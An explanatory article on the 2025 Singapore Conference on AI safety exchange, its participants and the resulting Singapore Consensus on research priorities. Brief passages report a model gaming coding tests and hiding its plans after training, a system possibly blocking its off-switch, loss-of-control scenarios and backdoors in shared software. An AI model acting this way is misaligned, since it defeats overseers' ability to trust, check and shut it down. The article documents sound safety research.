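# The 2025 Singapore Conference on AI: International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety

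## Why Singapore held the meeting, and who organised it

Singapore's government held the Singapore Conference on AI: International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (the Exchange) on 26 April 2025. More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research: how to test AI systems for danger, how to build them to behave as intended, and how to monitor them and step in once they are in use. The Exchange was the second edition of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), a series the government began in December 2023. The Exchange produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), which came out on 8 May.

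*Singapore AI Research Week 2025* (2025), Smart Nation Singapore's official programme for the week, lists the Exchange from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Saturday 26 April. *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the notice for the following year's meeting from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wrongly dates the first Exchange to May 2025, the month the document was published.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union pledged to set up AI safety institutes (AISIs) and link them in a network, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. These government-backed bodies test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Singapore, South Korea, France and Canada launched theirs after the summit. China attended the summit but did not join the pledge, so Chinese and Western safety researchers needed a different forum.

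The other background to the meeting is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks of AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments. Governments commissioned it at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the British AI safety institute housed its secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. The Consensus uses that definition and draws on the Report for many of its research proposals. The Exchange was meant to build on the Report's review of what scientists knew about the risks by settling what they should study next.

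### From twelve questions to the Paris summit

The first SCAI, held from 4 to 6 December 2023, was smaller and longer than the 2025 conference and covered a much wider range of subjects. It brought together 42 delegates from universities, companies and governments, according to *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), published by the ministry now called the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The delegates wrote twelve "SCAI Questions", meant to be basic but tractable, and sketched indicators that others could use to track progress on them.

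The twelve questions cover both research and policy. One is how to make AI models and systems reliable and trustworthy. Another is how AI could improve education worldwide, and a third is what governance structures and regulations would be best. About half of the questions directly concern safety or governance. The rest cover topics such as data sharing, scientific discovery and fair competition.

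The ninth question in the Singapore Conference on AI's *List of SCAI Questions* concerns catastrophic risks and ongoing harms. The delegates wrote into it that opinions differ on how severe, probable, urgent and recoverable these harms are. In 2023, they could therefore agree that the question mattered while recording their disagreement about the answer. The 2025 meeting had a narrower aim, but its list of priorities committed signatories to more than a list of questions would.

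The politics changed between the two meetings. France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 in Paris and named it the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS took the new name as a sign that the hosts had moved from an exclusive focus on safety towards AI adoption. Dozens of countries, including France, China and India, signed a closing statement that promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

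Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the British government cited national security and "global governance". JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. When Transformer published the draft statement in *Leaked*, it also reported doubts that the Trump administration would sign a text so concerned with diversity, inclusivity and sustainability.

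In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He called the Singapore government clever for showing that agreement existed. Tegmark had himself helped to plan the Exchange and to write the Consensus, which was published the same week he made these comments.

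Another reading of Paris is that the declaration itself was the problem. In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies (2025) collected experts' reactions at the summit. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, noted that the final statement contained nothing concrete about AI risks and did not mention the International AI Safety Report. By May, Davies was writing that the countries that declined to sign had done so because the declaration was empty, not because they objected to AI safety.

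That last step goes too far. The British government did not give emptiness as its reason in February, and Vance complained about regulation. Not everyone who cared about the harms of AI regretted the change of direction, either. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green criticised the summit from Oxford but welcomed its move away from "safety" rhetoric that they thought had fixated on existential threats. So there was real disagreement in Paris about how far to regulate AI and which dangers deserve attention first.

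A weaker version of Tegmark's claim holds. Researchers can agree on which technical problems are unsolved even when governments disagree about regulation, and the Exchange dealt with those technical problems. The Consensus covers technical research but not research on AI policy, so it avoided the most divisive issue at the Paris summit. For the same reason, the agreement in Singapore is weak evidence that the governments had moved any closer together.

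It is hard to tell how far the Paris summit prompted the meeting. Davies presents the Exchange as a step Singapore took instead of waiting for the next summit, in India in 2026. But the Exchange came only ten weeks after Paris, and there were other reasons to choose that week in April. Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, did not mention the unsigned declaration when she opened the Exchange, possibly out of tact. She mentioned the Paris summit only once, as the place where the International AI Safety Report was launched.

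### Why Singapore

Singapore builds none of the leading AI models, and Teo made this part of her case. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), she told participants that Singapore may not make the most advanced chips or originate the most sophisticated models, but could still choose to "contribute constructively". With a general election seven days away, she said that voters choose who governs them, but nobody gets to choose who shapes the course of AI, though everyone lives with the results. She was speaking of citizens, but her point largely applies to a small country that imports its AI as well.

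Singapore's working relations with both Washington and Beijing helped. Teo mentioned that her government had worked with the United States to align the two countries' approaches to AI governance, and that AI safety and governance had been among the main subjects of its Digital Policy Dialogue with China in 2024. In *About Trust Technologies*, IMDA described talks about joint research between Singapore's AI safety institute and its American and British counterparts. At a United Nations panel in February 2026, Teo recalled that Singapore, with six million people, had become the convener of the UN's Forum of Small States more than thirty years earlier (*Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, 2026). The trade journalist Damazo-Santos (2025) wrote in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* that the city-state had "quietly positioned itself as a neutral hub" for AI safety.

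Singapore also had a record in AI governance. In 2019 it published its Model AI Governance Framework, one of the first sets of AI governance principles from any government, and it later revised the framework for generative AI. It launched a guide to AI governance and ethics for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose working group on AI governance it chairs. In 2024 it ran a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which testers tried to provoke harmful or biased output from AI models in Asia-Pacific languages. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay by IMDA officials for the OECD, lists experts from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam among the participants, so IMDA had already included Chinese specialists in a safety exercise before the April 2025 conference.

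Teo had kept to this position even at the Paris summit. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, she announced on the first day a report on joint testing with Japan and a scheme to match companies that use generative AI with firms that can test it.

The date was also convenient, because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest research conferences in machine learning, met in Singapore from 24 to 28 April. It was ICLR's first meeting in Asia. ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 11,039 participants, of whom 10,435 came in person. The two largest contingents, from the United States (2,172 people) and China (1,946), made up more than a third of the conference. Teo's lower figure of some 8,500 dates from a speech she gave on the third day.

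Holding the Exchange in the same week as ICLR made it easier for the organisers to bring people together. Many of the AI safety experts they wanted already had a reason to be in Singapore, and nobody had to justify a trip to a political event. Two members of the Exchange's planning committee, Bengio and Dawn Song, had co-written papers that ICLR honoured that week. One of ICLR's three awards for outstanding papers went to research on why simple attacks can easily undo the safety training of language models. The Exchange was part of the Singapore AI Research Week, which the government organised around ICLR with dozens of talks and workshops.

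Teo argued for the meeting on the grounds that the science of AI safety is still young. Singapore, she said, has long set high standards in aviation, healthcare and financial regulation, and it wants to do the same for AI, with guardrails that leave room to innovate. But regulators in those other fields can draw on mature knowledge that AI safety still lacks. Since the first SCAI, AI systems had also become able to plan, delegate and carry out complex tasks. Running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost over 99 per cent less than in late 2022, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with closed ones. These changes could be seen as progress, but they also gave more people access to more capable systems.

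She also complained that important findings, once published, often fail to reach the policymakers who need them because the links between research and policymaking are too weak. In this context, she promised that the participants would "move from questions to action", a contrast with the twelve questions of 2023. The action she had in mind was partly a discussion of how to turn safety research into effective policy, and partly a joint "roadmap for global AI safety research", which she hoped would feed into a round table of digital ministers in Singapore a month later.

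The Consensus delivered the roadmap mentioned in that speech. It gives policymakers a list of research problems and a common vocabulary, and leaves the policies to them. It contains no new rules or commitments, and Teo had not promised any, though some people may have expected them when she spoke of "action".

### IMDA, the ministry and the Digital Trust Centre

IMDA organised the Exchange with support from MDDI, according to both the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* and the research week's programme. IMDA is a statutory board (a public agency with its own legal standing) that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital and media industries. Two of its staff were also among the five people who coordinated the writing of the Consensus.

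By contrast, the ministry itself ran the first SCAI in 2023 with the Smart Nation Group, the office in charge of the government's digital strategy. Their outside partner was the Topos Institute, an American research non-profit. The ministry was then called the Ministry of Communications and Information and took its present name in July 2024.

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University is the home of Singapore's AI safety institute, but it did not co-organise the Exchange. It is a national research centre for what Singapore calls trust technologies, and it has had a $50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation since October 2022. The government designated it as the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit. IMDA, which organised the Exchange, is the senior partner in the institute. According to the Singapore AI Safety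 Institute's *About Us*, IMDA is the responsible government agency, sets policy and deals with foreign counterparts, while the Centre drives the technical work.

The institute counts the Exchange among the international events it contributes to, but no official account describes the Centre as helping to organise the meeting. The institute's own notice, *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*, names no organiser. There is evidence of participation, since Song and colleagues list one contributor, Kwok Yan Lam, under "Singapore AISI". Luke Ong, a member of the planning committee, also came from Nanyang Technological University but is listed under the university's name. All the contributors took part as individuals.

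## Who took part

Eight academics made up the Expert Planning Committee, which shaped the programme and prepared the first draft of the Consensus. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj are at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI, and Dawn Song, who works on computer security, teach at the University of California, Berkeley. Max Tegmark is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Luke Ong, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University, was the only member based in Singapore, and no member was based in Europe.

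Six of the eight, all except Ong and Tegmark, had co-written "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of large-scale misuse of AI and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Xue had also signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Zhang was a senior adviser to Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Several members had therefore already agreed on joint texts across the US-China divide, on subjects harder to agree on than a list of research topics.

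### Counting the contributors

*Participants of SCAI 2025* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) has 111 entries, and the list of committee members and contributors in the Consensus is about as long. A later version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), lists 88 names as authors, but two IMDA officials, Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred, appear twice, so it has 86 authors.

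Roughly 25 people therefore contributed to the Consensus but are not listed as authors on the later version. They include the only contributors from Anthropic and Meta, and a member of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat. Their absence may mean very little, because company staff often need permission to put their names to a paper, and some people will have missed an email. But a list of participating companies based on the later version's authors would leave out Anthropic and Meta.

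Nearly half of the 86 authors worked at universities or public research institutes. More than a quarter worked for non-profit organisations, most of them concerned with AI safety or AI policy. Companies and government bodies each employed about a tenth. About a third of the authors worked in the United States, 15 in China, about a dozen in Singapore and about eight in Canada, with most of the rest in Europe. These figures count each author once, under their main employer at the time, and are approximate because some people had two jobs and some organisations work in several countries.

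Everyone on the list contributed to the document, but they were not necessarily in the room all day, and others could have attended without contributing. The organisers blur this distinction by heading the page "Participants" and labelling each entry "Contributor". Everyone took part as an individual, so being listed does not imply an employer's endorsement.

### Companies

The list includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which are most of the leading American developers. Their seniority varied widely. OpenAI's contributors included Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Adam Kalai, a research scientist. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Jong LEE* (2025) lists one of Google DeepMind's contributors as a software engineer. Anthropic and Meta had one contributor each.

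Davies described these people as representatives of their companies, and Tegmark told her that the companies had sent people because they wanted to share their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce". That is probably true of some of them. Heidecke could presumably speak with some authority about what OpenAI would find useful. But a company that lets one employee contribute in a personal capacity makes no commitment and gives up very little of that employee's time. The names are better evidence that safety researchers at rival companies share a view of the open problems than that the companies do.

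### The Chinese contributors

About 15 contributors, or roughly one in seven, worked at Chinese institutions: Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety. Compared with ICLR, the Chinese share of participants was a little smaller and the American share much larger. Americans outnumbered Chinese at the Exchange by roughly two to one.

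None of the Chinese contributors appears to have come from a commercial developer of AI models. They were academics, staff of state-backed laboratories and policy specialists, whereas the American contributors included people who build frontier models. This is a serious gap, because DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025, three months before the meeting, and Singer and colleagues took the release as confirmation that China's leading models could compete globally. There was also a precedent for including such firms. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. It is unclear whether the organisers invited Chinese companies and they declined.

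The Chinese contributors were closer to their government than their affiliations might suggest. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. Dong Ting works at a Tsinghua centre led by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership, as Singer and colleagues explain, so their participation can be useful even in an individual capacity.

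But these people are not typical of Chinese AI policy either. Singer and colleagues describe Xue and Zeng as part of a small group that spent years trying to interest Beijing in catastrophic risks while the leadership prioritized economic growth. China's rules on generative AI have mostly dealt with politically sensitive content. A Chinese official who enforces those rules might have chosen rather different research priorities.

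### Governments, non-profits and funders

Staff from the British, Japanese, South Korean, French and Singaporean AI safety institutes contributed, as did people from the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Some had technical jobs, such as Agnes Delaborde, who runs the department that evaluates AI and cybersecurity at LNE, the French national testing laboratory, which is part of France's institute. Others had more diplomatic jobs, such as Freya Hempleman, who is listed as international lead of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, at the British institute (Singapore Conference on AI, *Freya HEMPLEMAN*, 2025).

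The non-profit organisations that took part do different kinds of work. Some do technical research, such as FAR.AI, whose chief executive Adam Gleave attended, and METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Others, such as the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, mainly campaign or work on policy. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The participant list also included staff of companies that are trying to build it. Michael Belinsky came from Schmidt Sciences, a major philanthropic funder of AI safety research, which could use a shared list of priorities to decide which research to fund.

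### Conflicting reports of who attended

Press and official accounts describe the attendees differently. Davies wrote that "leaders from 11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU" attended, but the European Union is not a country and the attendees were not heads of government. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, refers to more than 100 AI experts from 11 countries, which fits the names on the list much better.

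CISS's *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from Dong's centre at Tsinghua, instead reports nearly 100 people from over a dozen countries, meeting on 26 and 27 April. The organisers' programme lists only 26 April, and they are the better source on their own event. The number of countries is harder to settle. CISS names nine: Singapore, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, China, Japan and South Korea, but not Canada, where Bengio and Maharaj work. The organisers may have counted people by employer and CISS by nationality, in which case a German at a British university would count for Britain in one total and for Germany in the other.

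A more important conflict is over whether the American safety institute took part. Wired reported in May 2025 that experts from the safety institutes of the United States, Canada, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea had attended, but the contributor list has nobody under an American safety institute. If the list is complete, the Exchange brought together American and Chinese researchers, as other meetings had already done. Wired's account would mean that it also brought together the two governments' own safety specialists, which would make it a diplomatic event of some importance.

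A reporter could fairly describe most of the Chinese contributors as experts from China's safety institute, even though the list gives only their home institutions. China's equivalent of a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight existing bodies. It was launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to DigiChina, its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most of the Chinese contributors came from these organisations, and Xue and Zeng had both helped to build the network.

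It is less certain how far such people speak for the Chinese state. Singer and colleagues found the network's claim to have government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear, and they saw few signs that it tests models itself. Its main job is to deal with foreigners. In July 2026, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, still described it as a collaborative network of the same eight bodies, "representing China" in exchanges with other institutes.

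A similar explanation might work for Canada, which also spread its institute's work across existing research organisations. It does not work for the United States, which set up its institute as a new body inside the government, so its staff would normally appear under its name. An American official may have come to listen without contributing to the text. That would have been prudent in April 2025, since the institute's future was uncertain and the new administration preferred to talk about the opportunities of AI. Or Wired may have made a mistake. In their own account of the day on the Singapore Conference on AI website, the organisers say only that the participants came from academia, industry and government, so the American institute's presence is unconfirmed.

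### How representative the group was

The organisers invited the Exchange's hundred or so participants for their concern for AI safety. The participants amounted to about one per cent of the researchers in Singapore for ICLR that week. Inviting such a group is a sensible way to write a research agenda in a day, but it means the Consensus cannot show what AI researchers in general think.

The regional balance was poor, although the Consensus has "global" in its title. Apart from Singapore, every country that CISS names is in East Asia, Western Europe or North America. Africa, South Asia, Latin America and the rest of South-East Asia had little or no representation among the authors. IMDA's red-teaming exercise a year earlier had a better balance, and included India and several South-East Asian countries. People in those countries use AI systems in languages that developers test less thoroughly,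 so they would probably care more about some research problems than a group from Berkeley and Beijing would. However, most of the companies and laboratories that could act on the Consensus are in countries that took part.

At least 14 of the 86 authors, about one in six, worked for organisations whose main concern is severe or existential danger from advanced AI, such as the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, Palisade Research and SaferAI. That is a far larger share than such groups would have at an ordinary machine-learning conference. The count excludes academics who share the concern, including most of the planning committee.

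Far fewer participants were best known for work on present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. The most prominent was Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of Humane Intelligence, who used to lead Twitter's team on algorithmic ethics. Critics such as Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, who fault the AI summits for focusing on existential threats, would have found much to object to in the Singapore guest list.

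The organisers have a partial defence. Many of the university researchers and government testers on the list work on ordinary reliability, such as whether a model gives correct answers or resists manipulation, which matters whichever harms one worries about. A meeting on technical safety research will also attract the people who do that research, and many of them took it up because they feared catastrophe. The imbalance matters most for the ranking of problems. The group is well placed to judge which technical questions about dangerous capabilities are still open, but less well placed to judge how much money those questions deserve compared with, say, research on bias in hiring software.

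Teo remarked that nobody gets to choose who shapes the course of AI, and this applied to the meeting too. The officials were the only participants who could be said to represent the general public.

The organisers answer that the text is open to revision. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as a "living document" that continues to welcome views from researchers around the world. IMDA also supported a later workshop in Singapore, hosted by Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Their announcement, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, presented it as a chance for "diverse voices" to assess what was working and what was missing. Thirty-eight people signed up, and the hosts had to approve each registration. Staff or founders of all three hosts had contributed to the original document, so the hosts were collecting criticism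 of a text they had helped to write.

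## How the day was run and the Consensus written

The Expert Planning Committee began work on the Consensus before the meeting by merging research agendas that AI companies, governments and academics had already written. The bibliography gives a good idea of which ones. Google DeepMind had just published its plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people at most intellectual tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic had each described what they thought safety research should cover, and the British AI safety institute had listed the topics it was offering grants for in 2025. Some of the academic agendas were older. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, dates from 2021, Richard Mallah's survey of the field from 2017, and a list of research priorities by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey from 2015.

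Merging lists tends to produce a longer list, because a laboratory can add an item it considers urgent without anyone having to argue for removing another. The Consensus also includes work by the people involved. One example is Bengio's "Scientist AI", a proposed system without goals of its own that would estimate how likely another system's action is to break safety rules. Another is assistance games, an approach Russell helped to develop, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what its user wants and has to learn it. A paper on oversight from Tegmark's group at MIT appears in two chapters, although the group released it only in late April, so somebody was still adding material around the time of the meeting.

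The committee sent a consultation draft to all the participants, who commented in writing and in person. Five coordinators worked the comments into a new version. Two of the coordinators were the IMDA officials, Lee and Wilfred. Stephen Casper of MIT and Sören Mindermann of Mila were probably two more, since Bengio and colleagues list these four names directly after the committee and everyone else in roughly alphabetical order. Casper and Mindermann had both helped write the International AI Safety Report, which may be one reason the chapters of the Consensus refer to it so closely.

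### Five hours for a hundred people

The timetable from SCAI (2025), last updated two days before the meeting, leaves out nothing but meals, coffee and drinks here:

| Time | Programme |
|---|---|
| 09:00–10:00 | Welcome by Singapore; keynote by Bengio on the International AI Safety Report and upcoming research directions |
| 10:30–12:00 | Session 1: developing safe and trustworthy AI systems |
| 13:00–14:00 | Breakout groups on particular topics |
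| 14:00–15:30 | Session 2: risk assessment |
| 16:00–17:00 | Session 3: controlling AI through monitoring and intervention |
| 17:00–18:00 | Summary of key takeaways and closing remarks |

The three sessions and the breakouts add up to five hours. A hundred people sharing that time equally, speaking one at a time and with no presentations, would have had three minutes each. At least one of the sessions had a panel, which left less time for everyone else. The breakouts were better suited to discussion because the groups could talk in parallel. In groups of ten, each person would have had six minutes.

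The time looks just as tight when divided by subject. The chapter on control has about twenty research topics under separate headings, and the session on control lasted an hour. This left three minutes per topic, hardly enough for one person to object and another to reply. The participants could react to the text, point out gaps and argue over a few passages, but they cannot have worked out the wording of a whole chapter in the room. Most of the detail must have come from the committee's draft and the written comments. The participants had one day to discuss a document that runs to about 40 pages in its published form, with 148 references, whereas the first SCAI had spent three days on its twelve questions.

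This arrangement gave the eight committee members considerably more influence than the people who commented. Readers of a draft are quick to correct mistakes in their own field, but much less likely to notice that a subject is missing or to propose a different structure. The arrangement was not improper, and a hundred people could not have drafted the text together.

Attendees have left only short accounts of the day. CISS reported that Dong Ting spoke on the risk assessment panel and joined a discussion of the conference report, though the timetable lists no session under that name. CISS published its notice on 30 April and already called the outcome a "Singapore Consensus", so the organisers had apparently settled on the word "consensus" more than a week before the final text came out. Xue, speaking to Davies, praised a "comprehensive synthesis of cutting-edge research on AI safety". Neither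 account mentions any disagreement.

The final text came out twelve days after the meeting. That was enough time to correct and extend a draft, but it would have been very little time to rebuild a chapter and get a hundred people to agree to it.

### The three research areas

The Consensus covers technical research on general-purpose AI, including language models, systems that also handle images or sound, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The drafters deliberately left out political questions, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. They organised the research on the model of defence in depth, an engineering approach that uses several layers of protection in case one fails. The 2025 document has three areas, and the 2026 Consensus added a fourth.

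Risk assessment aims to find out how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task such as a cyberattack with the help of an AI system and others attempt it without. The difference between the two groups' results is an estimate of how much the system would help someone with bad intentions. Such studies depend on good measurement. The contributors also wanted more work on measurement, because existing tests often measure a system's skill at taking tests and may not predict how it behaves in real use.

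The second area, development, follows a sequence from safety engineering in which engineers specify what a system should do, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. The first step is harder than it sounds. In one case from the Consensus, the specification for programming tasks rewarded passing tests, and a model wrote "let's hack" and found ways to pass them without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it kept making them but learned to conceal them.

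The control area covers systems already in use. Even an off-switch, the obvious example, is a research problem. A system may run on many machines at once. If it is driving a car, another system has to take over before anyone can safely turn it off. A sufficiently capable system might also stop people from using the switch, in which case engineers need a design that gives it no reason to.

The Consensus is less clearly separated from policy than its statement of scope suggests. Its section on control includes research on how institutions and norms could adapt to AI systems that act as autonomous entities, and on how organisations should coordinate after an accident. Political scientists have at least as much to offer this research as engineers. Tegmark told Davies that he hoped governments would treat AI like biotechnology, with national safety standards and compulsory trials, which the Consensus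 does not call for.

### Areas of mutual interest

The Consensus labels some research an "area of mutual interest", meaning work that competing companies or countries would have their own reasons to share. Competing aircraft manufacturers, for example, voluntarily share data about accidents because each can learn from faults in the others' aircraft and prevent similar accidents in its own. The contributors thought that AI developers and governments could pool records of serious AI incidents for the same reason. They made similar cases for comparing how well companies' risk-management frameworks work and for setting risk thresholds, the points at which a test result should trigger countermeasures. The Decoder gives the example that competitors could agree in advance on what to do when tests show that a system helps with cyberattacks.

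*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), the paper behind this idea, came out in the same month as the meeting. It examined how joint safety research could backfire. Such research might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or let a partner do deliberate damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. At least five of the paper's authors, including Bengio and Mindermann, also contributed to the Consensus.

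Bucknall and colleagues applied these four tests to four fields of research and found two of the fields easier for rivals to cooperate on. One is verification, which means checking a claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Confirming a claim need not reveal much else, though an inspector in a data centre may still see security arrangements that the owner would rather hide. The other is protocols, or agreed procedures and standards, which give little away because they consist mostly of what all sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues judged shared infrastructure and evaluations to be harder, but did not advise against them.

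They also had a precedent from a much more dangerous rivalry. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Fewer accidents benefited both sides, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Tegmark similarly told Davies that rival governments do not want "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries.

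Thresholds, incident reports and risk-management frameworks all count as protocols in this scheme, so most of what the Consensus labels as mutual interest is fairly safe to share. Tests for dangerous capabilities count as evaluations, and there the contributors distinguished between sharing findings and sharing methods. A company or country that discovers a new system could help criminals around the world may want to warn others so they can prepare, but methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

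Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which researchers found made it much better at many tasks. Some developers now put that instruction directly into their reasoning models. The same technique helps evaluators find the most a system can do and helps developers make it do more. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a way to measure their progress.

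In practice it will be hard to share warnings without sharing the methods behind them. A laboratory that receives a warning from a rival will want to know how the rival found out, and an honest answer may well include the method. Without it, the warning is hard to check and could even be a bluff. Part of the solution may be technical. The contributors proposed evaluations that hide the model's parameters from the tester and the tests from the developer, and Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments that keep test data private. None of this existed at the scale that two mutually suspicious governments would need.

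### What kind of consensus

The Consensus is a synthesis of points on which, according to its drafters, the participants broadly agreed. It contains no vote, ranking or record of dissent. On the conference website, Bengio and colleagues write that the document is meant to "demonstrate substantial consensus" on important research areas, which is different from finding out whether consensus exists. Its chapter on risk assessment recommends a stricter procedure, the Delphi method, but there is no sign that anyone used it on the Consensus itself. In that method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, usually anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

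The drafters found points of agreement even where opinions differed, as with loss of control. The term covers scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it, either because they gradually handed control over or because the systems worked to undermine it. The Consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding, from January 2025, that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for this. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the consequences would be so severe. The Consensus concludes that the field needs better methods for assessing the risk.

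Someone who dismisses the danger and someone who expects it can both accept that conclusion. Each expects the research to support their own view, and if it goes well, at least one of them will have to change their mind. One proposal is to estimate how often each of the most promising control strategies would succeed, which would at least give the two camps a specific figure to debate. The agreement is real and sensible, but it doesn't settle how much a funder should spend on the problem, because that depends largely on the probability that the experts disagree about.

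The passage is also less neutral than it looks. Directly after describing the disagreement, it quotes a statement by AI company heads and researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it quotes no sceptic. Assessing loss of control and controlling AGI and still more capable systems each have their own section, while inequality, privacy, mental health and the effects on jobs appear together in a list of things that field tests might study. The Consensus doesn't formally rank its subjects, but the space each one gets works as an informal ranking, and it matches the concerns of the people who were invited.

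The drafters handled disputed terms in a similar way, with a glossary that defines them for this document only. "Alignment", for example, has many definitions in the research literature, some of which contradict each other. A common one refers to an AI's goals and values, but scientists do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. The drafters noted that much research in practice uses a plainer meaning, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Participants could accept that meaning for this document without giving up the definitions they preferred.

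The agreement can be criticised as easy to reach, since few safety researchers would deny that better tests, sturdier safeguards and more reliable off-switches are worth having. Choosing between them is harder, and some 25 numbered topics in no order of importance give little help to a funder with money for five projects. The Singapore Conference on AI had promised more, describing the purpose of the day as to "articulate and set priorities". When Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub later held their workshop on the document, their invitation opened with a question that one would expect a list of priorities to have answered: "which safety priorities matter most?"

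In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA's officials reject the criticism, calling the Consensus "not merely a list of ideas" but a shared roadmap and a common language. "Roadmap" is a generous term for a document without an order or a timetable. The claim about a common language is stronger, because researchers in Beijing and California need to mean the same thing by "robustness" before they can compare results on it, and the Consensus gives them a definition that people from both places have worked on.

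Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Consensus is coordination, and only among individuals. But Bucknall and colleagues count broad reviews of the science among the things rivals can safely produce together, and they suggest that such reviews could make further agreement easier, provided that governments do not bend them to national interests. Among rivals, a list can be useful even if every contributor would have agreed to each item separately. A scientist who has to justify a joint project to a nervous university or ministry can point to a text with respected names from both sides. Ranking the items would have made the list more useful to funders, but the contributors would have had to settle how likely the various dangers are, which they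 could not have done in a day.

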